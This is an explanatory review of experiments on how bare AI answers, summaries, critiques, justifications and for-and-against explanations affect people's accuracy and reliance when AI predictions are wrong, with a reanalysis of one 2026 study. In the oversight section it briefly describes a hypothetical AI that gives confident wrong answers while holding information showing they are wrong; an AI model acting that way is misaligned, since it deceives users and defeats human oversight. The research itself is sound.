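# How explanation type affects users' accuracy and trust when AI predictions are wrong

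## What are prediction-only, summary and critique explanations?

People consult AI systems on questions they must then settle themselves, such as whether a news claim is true, which diagnosis fits, or whether a piece of code is safe to run. Researchers call the system's answer a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, and the reasons or comments that come with it an explanation. Explainable AI research began with narrow systems, whose explanations were often highlighted words or scores for the features that had most influenced the prediction. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, instead write fluent paragraphs of reasons, and they can do so as readily for a wrong answer as for a right one. The user has to judge whether the answer is right. Designers can show her the answer alone, a summary of the reasons for it, or a critique of it.

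An invented case shows the difference. A local reporter wants to check the claim that her town's libraries lent more printed books in 2023 than in any earlier year. She gives the claim to an AI system together with the library service's annual report. The claim is false: the report does have a record total of 610,000 loans for 2023, but that total includes e-books, audiobooks and films, and loans of printed books peaked in 2015. The AI's verdict is "true" all the same. The reporter might see any of these displays:

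| Display | What the reporter reads |
|---|---|
| Prediction-only | True. |
| Summary | True. The annual report gives 610,000 loans for 2023, the highest total since the service began to publish figures. The next highest was 540,000, in 2015. |
| Critique | True. Possible problem: the figure of 610,000 covers all loans, including e-books and films. The claim is about printed books, and the answer cites no figure for those. |

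Everything in the summary is true except the verdict. The error is in an unstated step from loans to printed books, and the reporter will catch it only if she wonders what the library counts as a loan. The critique points it out to her directly. A worse critic might have missed the step and complained that library services like to publish flattering figures, which may be true but is irrelevant to this mistake.

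In general terms, a prediction-only display gives the user the AI's answer without reasons. A supporting explanation is text that gives reasons for the answer, and a summary is a supporting explanation that condenses the evidence or reasoning behind the answer. A critique points out possible flaws in the answer or the reasoning.

A critique names a possible flaw, so the answer may still be correct. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave a language model a question and an answer and had it name a flaw. One answer in their data placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game in which the kingdom exists. The team made the model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and separately scored whether the answer had a flaw. A user who sees only the critique therefore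 cannot treat its existence as a sign that the answer is wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a more specific format for computer code, in which each comment refers to a quoted passage of the answer. One comment points out that a function meant to open files only inside a safe folder checks just the start of the file's path, so a folder with a similar name would pass. Models that write such critiques can also report bugs that do not exist.

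Prediction-only displays vary in how much information they give. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), an experiment on whether online reviews were genuine, participants in the baseline condition saw the AI's verdict on each review without an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which used a fact-checking task, the "no explanation" group also saw the system's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents. A comparison with that group therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict alone.

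### The nearest relatives

A summary of a model's reasoning is easy to confuse with its reasoning trace, which is the text that many current models generate before their final answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it, since the same reasoning can be shown as a chain of steps, a plan with its execution or a list of subproblems. They also do not treat the trace as a faithful record of the model's internal computation, because earlier work had found that such texts can omit the factors that determined the answer.

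*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes a reasoning trace and its summary for the same calculus problem. The trace, from DeepSeek R1, is long and repetitive, with rechecks of the main rule and a second look at the answer options. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to stay under 250 words, produced a summary that is much easier to read but slightly wrong. It describes the function being integrated as symmetric, when in the trace the limits of integration were symmetric. The final answer was still correct, but the example shows that a summary can contain errors that the original reasoning did not. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of traces and withhold the traces themselves.

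A justification written after the fact can look just like a summary on the screen. A summary condenses evidence or reasoning that existed before the answer, whereas for a justification a model receives the finished answer and writes reasons for it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model solved the problems and another, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. DeepSeek V3 was told to explain why the predicted answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Both kinds of text count as supporting explanations, but a justification of this sort is more like a defense of the answer than a report of how it was reached.

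A confidence score shows how certain a system is without giving reasons. Warren and colleagues tested a system that correctly judged false the claim that windmills never repay the energy spent building them, but gave that verdict a confidence score of only 31%. A user who relied on the score alone would have had reason to discard a correct answer. The researchers also tested a hybrid, a prose account of which passages in the evidence raised or lowered the system's certainty.

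Retrieved evidence is the source material itself. In the library case, it would be the page of the annual report that breaks down the loan figures by type. The summary contains only what the AI selected from that page, and it misleads the reporter because it omits the breakdown. Warren and colleagues kept the two separate on the screen, showing the explanation from the start and having participants click on boxes to open the documents.

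The last related type is the for-and-against explanation, which gives reasons why the answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong. A critique gives only the reasons it may be wrong. Palod and colleagues had one model write both parts, with up to 250 words for each, so a user could have twice as much text to read as with a one-sided justification. The model has to write objections even when the answer is correct. For the calculus problem, it listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, though the solution contained no such mistake. *Dissenting Explanations* instead showed the explanation for the AI's verdict, followed by one from a second model that had actually predicted the opposite.

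Some designs go further than for-and-against displays and leave the conclusion to the user. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) favours this approach and criticises the common "recommend and defend" design, in which the system offers a conclusion and then reasons for it. Under the favoured approach, a system might list evidence for and against each possible verdict on the library claim and recommend none of them. Such designs fall outside the comparison between a bare answer, a summary and a critique because the user would have no prediction to accept or reject.

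### What a critique can be about

A critique can dispute the AI's answer or a step in its reasoning. One critique of the answer is that the verdict should be "false" because loans of printed books peaked in 2015. One critique of the reasoning is that the figure for all loans cannot settle a question about printed books. Wrong answers and faulty reasoning often occur together, but faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. If printed loans had reached a record in 2023, the AI's verdict would have been right even though it relied on the wrong figure. Readers who treat every flaw in the reasoning as proof of a wrong answer will therefore reject some correct answers. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) includes both kinds of critique in its definition of critique ability, which is the capacity to identify flaws in a model's response, including faulty reasoning.

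A critique can also concern the user's own reasoning. Suppose the reporter writes that she believes the claim because the new branch library is always full. A useful reply would point out that people can visit without borrowing anything. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues for AI in this role, as a "provocateur" that questions the user's work and assumptions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) tested an assistant called ExtendAI, which gives feedback on the user's written rationale. The "provocations" in *It makes you think* (2025), however, are critiques of the AI's output, since they are AI-written objections and alternatives to the AI's own suggestions. Findings about one kind of critique may not apply to the other, because someone who gets comments on her own argument has done some thinking before the AI responds and may have no AI verdict to overrate.

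### Correct, partly correct and wrong

A prediction is correct when the answer is right and any reasons given for it are sound. It is wrong when the answer is false, even if the text around it is accurate, as in the library summary. A prediction can be partly correct in two ways. It may have right and wrong parts, as when the AI confirms the claim that library loans rose and library budgets fell, but only the first half is true. Or it may reach the right answer for faulty reasons, as when the AI correctly judges a claim about total loans but relies on a figure from a neighbouring town.

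The second form, a correct decision with a flawed explanation, is easier to miss. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research that found agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a finding that most people given a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two before they doubted the decision. Whether the flaw matters depends on what the user does next. It does no harm if a reporter needs only the verdict, but it leads to a published error if the reporter prints the neighbouring town's figure from the explanation.

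Overreliance means accepting a prediction that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is correct. The reporter who prints the library claim as true has overrelied. If the verdict had been right and she had dropped the story because a critique made her nervous, she would have underrelied. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that older research on automation called these two failures misuse and disuse. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) uses the term adequate reliance for accepting correct predictions and rejecting incorrect ones. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Making people more or less willing to accept predictions in general reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

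These definitions fit poorly when a prediction is partly correct. A user who can only accept or reject the whole prediction must either keep the error or lose the correct part, so she needs a way to accept some parts and reject others.

### Trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, describes trust as the user's subjective view of a system and reliance as how the user observably acts on its advice. Researchers measure trust by asking users about it (for example, having them rate "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a scale from one to seven) and reliance by recording whether users go along with a given answer.

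Users' stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they follow it. A reporter on a deadline may distrust the tool but print its verdict because she has nothing else, while another may rate it highly and still check with the library. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found that explanations were associated with higher stated trust but less following of the AI's suggestions, though only 31 people completed their trust questionnaire. Despite its name, "false trust" in the experiment by Palod and colleagues is based on participants' verdicts about particular answers, not their trust ratings. It measures how often the answers they judged correct were in fact wrong.

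### The hope and the fear

Explanations are meant to help the reader spot bad reasons. A bare "true" gives the reporter no reasons to check. The summary contains the word "loans", which may be enough if she knows how libraries count. She can spot a flaw this way only if it shows in the text and she knows enough to recognise it. A critique requires less knowledge because another system has already looked for flaws, but she must be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

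A well-written explanation may persuade users to accept a wrong answer. Spillner and colleagues draw on a distinction between a plausible explanation, which sounds convincing to people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the system really worked. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. To show how far the two can differ, they created "bogus" explanations for a simulated AI that guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the guess as though it were based on that line. The explanations were fluent and specific, and some praised the singer's delivery, which the supposed AI could not have heard. A critique can mislead in the same way, because a well-written objection may persuade readers to reject a correct answer.

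Researchers who study AI oversight (how people can supervise and correct AI systems) have a further reason to care, because they expect people to have to judge outputs they could not have produced themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. McAleese and colleagues predicted that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess model outputs reliably. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider a worse case, in which a system gives confident but wrong answers, people fail to find the errors when they check, and the system has information showing that the answers are wrong. Saunders and colleagues proposed critiques as a partial remedy, hoping that a critic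 as capable as the model that wrote the answer could help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss.

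## How is such a study designed and scored?

To test whether a summary or a critique helps, researchers show people questions with an AI's answers, vary what accompanies those answers, and count how often people's final answers are correct. Experiments differ in their tasks, procedures and AI error rates, and these differences can determine which explanation appears to help most.

### The task and the AI's errors

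Researchers can score participants only on questions with known answers, which pushes them towards tasks with clear answers, and people don't need an AI's help with many of those. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) checked 53 language datasets built for research on explanations. They asked whether each task had a real application and realistic inputs, and whether it took people effort or skill. Only 17 passed. One popular dataset failed because people can easily answer its questions themselves, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. Another supplied a professional fact-checker's report on each health claim, which would not exist for a claim that nobody had checked yet. The team recommended four datasets, after also requiring that the task carry more than a low risk of harm and dropping two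 datasets for quality problems.

Their last condition is that the AI should be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it needs no supervision. A task can stop meeting this condition as models improve. On one of the four datasets, about claims in non-disclosure agreements, the team's fine-tuned model (Flan-T5-3B) beat the previous best score by 24.5 points.

The answer key can also be wrong. In a small follow-up, people with legal training answered only contract questions that the model had apparently got wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of the responses and changed the official answer in 11. On those 29, the participants' F1 score, a standard measure of labelling accuracy, rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. This method favoured the participants, because the researcher changed a label only when he or she agreed with the participant's reasoning. Even so, mistakes in the key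 seem to be concentrated among the AI's apparent errors, which are the items researchers use to measure overreliance.

Experimenters can use the AI's errors as they occur or select them. Natural errors are realistic, but a good model makes few of them and tends to make them on hard questions, so a participant may answer wrongly because the question is hard rather than because the AI misled them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4o produce both correct and incorrect advice for the same questions. However, a model told to argue for a wrong answer may write differently than when it makes a real mistake.

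In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, who also ran the Eurovision experiment, asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Simple models got more than 95% of cases right, which would have left less than one error on average in a set of 15. The researchers therefore scripted 11 right and 4 wrong suggestions, then created explanations to fit them. For a second round, they trained a real model and deliberately kept it at the same accuracy.

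The share of wrong predictions varies widely as a result. It was half in the experiment by Bo and colleagues and about a quarter in the student task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and the AI was wrong 23% of the time across them.

### What participants know and see

Expectations about the AI affect how often people accept its answers. Someone who knows that the AI is right four times in five, and has no idea of the answer herself, does best to accept everything. Spillner and colleagues gave no feedback after each case, to avoid influencing trust. In the contract experiments, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried giving feedback after each decision. When the model was right, participants were right 84% of the time with feedback and 77% without it. In a follow-up, they warned participants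 that the AI had probably mislabelled every example, so it tested whether the explanation of a known error is useful rather than whether people can detect the error.

The AI's name can also create expectations. In their closing questionnaire, Bo and colleagues asked about "ChatGPT's advice", though half of that advice was wrong by design, presumably more than most participants expected.

Most experimenters show each participant one type of explanation. Others show everyone all the types, on different questions and in varied order. They can then compare each person's results with her own, so it doesn't matter if some people are more trusting than others, and the experiment needs fewer participants. The drawback is that participants carry lessons from one type of explanation to the next. Once a critique has taught the reporter that library totals include e-books, she will look for the same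 mistake when she next reads a summary.

Participants don't always read the explanations they are given. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that item, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, participants spent about half as much time on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them than when it disagreed. If two explanation types give the same results, it may be because few people read either.

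### One answer or two

In the simplest procedure, participants see the question and the AI's answer together and respond once. The researcher counts how often their response matches the AI's when the AI is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out that some participants who gave the AI's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without seeing it. Raees and Papangelis similarly object that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced the person.

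In a before-and-after design, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. If a participant's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes. The table follows the scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which calls underreliance "incorrect self-reliance".

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps her answer | Person switches to the AI's |
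|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct AI reliance |

Bo and colleagues used this design with 400 online participants. Each answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw GPT-4o's advice in one of four displays, and answered again. The basic display gave an answer with supporting reasons. The other three added a disclaimer asking the user to verify the information, coloured the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or gave the reasons but left the answer implicit. The experiment compares ways of presenting a supporting explanation, since it had no prediction-only group and no critique.

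The student experiment did have a prediction-only group. The other three groups also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people. They were right in 65.5% of cases before they saw the AI's suggestion and in 72.3% afterwards, slightly below the AI's own 73%. When the suggestion differed from their answer, they switched 48% of the time if the suggestion was right and 34% if it was wrong.

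Those rates cover only disagreements, so they cannot be compared directly with acceptance rates from a one-answer experiment. A rough conversion is possible if participants' first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. Under that assumption, when the AI was right, 65.5% of participants already agreed with it and 48% of the rest switched to its answer, for about 82% acceptance. When it was wrong, 34.5% had already chosen the same wrong answer and 34% of the rest switched to it, for about 57%. In a one-answer study, all 57% would count as overreliance, though well over half of it would come from participants who had chosen the wrong answer before seeing the AI's.

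Asking participants for a first answer also changes their behaviour. Bo and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that paid online participants with no stake in a question may otherwise just copy the AI, but they acknowledge that a first attempt can make people think harder. In the student experiment, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. Before-and-after studies may therefore understate overreliance among people who go straight to the AI.

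If participants see a prediction and its explanation together, either could have caused a change of mind. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a prediction-only group or by revealing the prediction and explanation at different times. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a multi-stage design to reveal them separately. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues let participants see the model's prediction and make a guess before they saw any explanation. Neither highlighted words nor influential training examples reliably improved participants' scores, which were at least 9.5 points below the model's own score in every condition.

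### How accuracy depends on the AI

Let p be the share of predictions that are correct, a the share of correct predictions that users accept, and b the share of wrong predictions that they accept. In a task with two options, a user is right if she accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one, so

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

Discrimination is a − b. It does not contain p, whereas accuracy does. Suppose that people who see only the prediction accept 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that a summary raises both rates by 15 percentage points:

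| | Prediction-only | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (a) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (b) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination (a − b) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy when it is right 50% of the time | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy when it is right 30% of the time | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The summary has made people more willing to accept predictions, but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. If the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions both rise by d, users' accuracy changes by d·(2p − 1), where p is the proportion of the AI's predictions that are correct. Accuracy therefore rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half. A researcher who used an AI with 80% accuracy could truthfully report that summaries raised users' accuracy by nine points,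 while another who picked mostly wrong predictions to study errors could report that the same summaries lowered it by six. In the 80% case, users who accepted every prediction without reading would score 0.80, higher than the groups with and without summaries.

The overall acceptance rate alone is no better as a score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. The users are right every time if they reject exactly the wrong predictions, but only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones.

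Berger and colleagues found a similar dependence on p in real data. They compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. Given those two figures, the advantage would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

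In the same data, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. In the student experiment, the figures were 48% and 34%. The gap is 14 points in both, although judges in the student experiment switched much more often.

The formula needs adjusting for tasks with more than two options, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. Each LSAT question had five options, and Bo and colleagues therefore scored decisions about the advice separately from final accuracy. When participants' first answers differed from the advice, they followed it at these rates:

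| Display | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with reasons | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With uncertain words coloured | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Colouring uncertain words and leaving the answer implicit both reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the correct advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the two rates, the team's measure of appropriate reliance. The disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates, so the evidence for this improvement comes from two LSAT questions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. Across all displays, it rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but could have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen the right answer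 when either they or the model had it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more demanding benchmark, the best score achievable by combining the information in the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation. Researchers can calculate it only if they recorded the person's first answer.

### Which measure of discrimination?

Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, is another way to separate discrimination from willingness to accept. It converts the hit rate H (how often people say yes when they should) and the false alarm rate F (how often they say yes when they shouldn't) into positions on a normal curve, written Z(H) and Z(F). Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F). The criterion, c = −0.5·[Z(H) + Z(F)], measures how much evidence people want before they say yes, and a lower value means they want less.

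Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Most of them saw GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers had set to 70% accuracy. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people without AI, it was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation with uncertainty cues. Both groups were therefore more willing to say that a theme was present, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

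In that experiment, a hit means finding a theme that is present, whether or not the AI suggested it. The same formulas work for acceptance of AI advice, with a as the hit rate and b as the false alarm rate. For the invented summary, the result differs slightly from that of a − b: sensitivity is 0.78 for prediction-only and 0.91 for the summary. The ratio a/b, which Bo and colleagues used, is instead higher for prediction-only (1.75) than for the summary (1.55). A small advantage on one of these three measures can vanish or reverse on another, and readers can check this only if a paper reports both a and b.

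### Testing whether an explanation helps people discriminate

The key question is whether an explanation affects users' acceptance of correct predictions differently from their acceptance of wrong ones. This interaction between explanation type and correctness equals the rise in a minus the rise in b, which is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 in the worked example. Testing only whether summaries raise acceptance would find a clear effect there, but it would not show whether they help users tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

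Measuring an interaction requires a large sample because the uncertainty in four rates adds up. With 100 independent answers behind each rate in the example, the 95% margin of error on the change in discrimination would be about ±0.18, and a real improvement of 0.10 would usually go undetected. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the experimenter would need about 650 answers per rate. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each participant sees 15 predictions, only three of those predictions are wrong, so she would need more than 200 people for each explanation type.

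Even that assumes independent answers, and they aren't independent. A credulous participant may accept all 15 predictions, and an easy question may get the same response from everyone. A mixed-effects model allows for both. In its simplest form it is

log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β₁·E + β₂·C + β₃·E·C + u + w

where E is 1 for a summary and 0 for prediction-only, and C is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The term u is the person's general readiness to accept, and w is the same for the item. The coefficient β₃ is the interaction, here measured in log-odds. Because of u and w, the model does not count 15 answers from one credulous participant as 15 separate pieces of evidence. If some items have unusually persuasive summaries, it also needs a term that lets the effect of the summary vary from item to item.

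More participants can't make up for too few items. Bo and colleagues tested 400 people but used only two LSAT questions and two jars. In the student task, each person saw four wrong suggestions. If one of the four happened to have a very convincing text, adding another thousand participants would only make the estimate of that text's effect more precise.

Spillner and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with terms for person and item, but not for whether the AI was right. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation, with a very wide margin of error (2.0 to 21.7), and had much less effect on people with experience of AI. This is evidence that text explanations are persuasive, but not that they help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. The team gives only a descriptive breakdown for that, and it isn't encouraging. People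 without AI experience who read text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For experienced people the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) comes closer to the test described here because it models the two kinds of correct decision separately, again with terms for participants and items. People who took longer to decide were less likely to adopt correct advice and more likely to resist wrong advice, a pattern that a general reluctance to switch would also produce.

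### How much could an explanation add?

Some tasks leave little for an explanation to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to estimate the room for improvement. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every feature of a case relates to the right answer and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If she can't see the case, she has only base rates to go by. When 60% of reviews are genuine, for example, she calls every review genuine and is right 60% of the time. If reading the reviews would raise her accuracy to 85%, the 25-point difference is the "theoretic value of explanation". This is the most anyone could gain over base rates by using the information in the case, with or without an explanation.

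Guo and colleagues prove formally that an explanation derived only from the case and the prediction has no value to this ideal reader, because she could have worked it out herself. It can help real people only because they miss things. For example, the reporter's annual report already lists e-book loans separately, and the critique keeps her from overlooking them. A critic that consulted a second document would add new information, and the calculation would then have to include that document.

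Because people already know something before they see an explanation, the "human-complementary value" is the gain an ideal reader could still get from the explanation after taking into account the decisions people make without it. The "behavioral value" is the change found in the experiment, the average score with the explanation minus the average score without it. If the behavioral value is small, the other two values help show whether people used the explanation badly or whether it could not have helped much. With long texts, these limits are estimates, because no two cases are alike and the researchers have to group similar ones before calculating them.

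Guo and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They did poorly alone, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews as examples raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a margin of error that overlaps the others. Random highlights carry almost no information about whether a review is genuine, so people may have read more closely or followed the AI more often. The behavioral value doesn't show which happened because it averages over correct and wrong predictions.

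In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. One type highlighted evidence for both answers, much like a for-and-against explanation. It made no difference to accuracy for books and lowered it by 2 points for beers. The researchers estimated that the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say their method would have predicted the failure, but they did the calculation when the results were already known.

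## What happens when one experiment compares a bare answer, a summary and a case for and against?

A full test would show separate groups a prediction alone, a summary or a critique, and would include correct, partly correct and wrong predictions. A search up to October 2026 found no experiment with all nine combinations, though it did not cover medical databases, where some trials of diagnostic AI appear. The closest is the false-trust experiment that Palod and colleagues published in May 2026. They compared a prediction alone, a summary and a for-and-against explanation, and reported separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. No group saw a critique on its own, and the team scored every answer as either right or wrong.

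### Five groups and eight problems

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. All the answers, including the wrong ones, came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The team recruited high school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five groups. They wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Someone who can work out the answer may ignore the explanation, and then every type looks equally useful.

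| Group | What participants saw with the answer | Model that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Nothing | None |
| Reasoning trace | The full text R1 generated before its answer | DeepSeek R1 |
| Summary | The trace, condensed to under 250 words | GPT-4o-mini |
| Justification | Reasons why the answer is correct, up to 250 words | DeepSeek V3 |
| For-and-against | Reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, up to 250 words each | DeepSeek V3 |

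The displays also differed in layout. The trace and the summary appeared above the answer, under the label "AI reasoning". The justification and the for-and-against text appeared below the answer, and both began with the words "This answer may be correct because".

Each participant judged eight answers, four correct and four wrong. Four of the problems, two from each category, were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Only those who said they knew it gave their own answer. Everyone then judged whether the AI was correct and rated their confidence and their trust in the system. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The team expected the session to take about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two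 and a half minutes per problem, little time to read a full trace.

Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are nearly always right, whatever explanation they read. With an even split, users' accuracy also depends only on discrimination, as the earlier formula implies.

### The results

| Group | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy | Explanation rated helpful |
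|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | Not asked |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| For-and-against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 56.5% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, and these are inconsistent with the acceptance rates. The table has no trust column because Palod and colleagues published no results from their trust ratings, although participants gave a rating after every problem and three more at the end.

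### Better sorting, or more doubt?

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, all four explanation groups told right answers from wrong ones better than the prediction-only group, and the trace group did as well as the for-and-against group. These results do not support their conclusion that only the for-and-against explanation improved this ability. They also say that traces and justifications persuaded people to accept answers whether or not they were correct.

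Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who read a trace accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones. The summary group accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, although the team attributes that combination only to the for-and-against group. Only the justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, by less than four percentage points.

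The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3% for the prediction-only baseline, 43.9% for the justification, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the for-and-against text. Every explanation lowered false trust, yet according to the introduction, traces and justifications "significantly increased" it over the baseline. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that the baseline was highest and attributes this to participants' limited knowledge.

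Compared with a bare prediction, the for-and-against text lowered false trust without making people accept fewer answers overall. The percentages imply that each of these two groups judged 192 answers (24 people's worth, one fewer than planned) and accepted 110. The prediction-only group accepted 58 correct answers and 52 wrong ones, while the for-and-against group accepted 65 correct and 45 wrong. The whole improvement was seven more correct answers accepted and seven more wrong ones rejected.

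Compared with the trace, the for-and-against text only made people more doubtful. They accepted wrong and correct answers each about seven points less often. Compared with the justification, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of correct answers by six. A designer who replaced a one-sided justification with a for-and-against text could expect users to be somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but also much more cautious overall.

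Signal detection measures, calculated from the same rates, give the same result. The criterion is −0.18 for prediction-only and −0.19 for the for-and-against text, so these two groups were about equally willing to accept the AI's answer. Readers of the trace (−0.39) and the justification (−0.42) were more willing. Sensitivity is 0.16 for prediction-only, 0.54 for the for-and-against text and 0.57 for the trace.

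With a more accurate AI, the extra caution could make users less accurate overall. If acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 80% of the time, users would score 67.6% with the justification and 64.8% with the for-and-against text. They would score higher with the justification whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. Acceptance rates would probably change, though, because people learn to trust a better system.

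Palod and colleagues also report F0.5, a score for cases where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. They rank the for-and-against text highest, at 0.606, compared with 0.589 for the trace. But applying their formula to the acceptance rates in the table gives 0.609 for the trace, so the two are nearly equal even on this score.

### How much of this could be chance?

Each acceptance rate in the table is based on 96 or 100 judgments. The for-and-against text improved discrimination by 14.6 points over prediction-only, but the margin of error is about ±20 points, even if we treat every judgment as independent. An experiment would need roughly 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. The trace's improvement is just as uncertain.

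Palod and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models with terms for person and problem, and compared every other group with the for-and-against group. Of their 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, two reached the usual threshold for significance:

- The prediction-only group had 28% lower odds of a right judgment (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.97).
- The justification group had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (interval 1.11 to 2.70).

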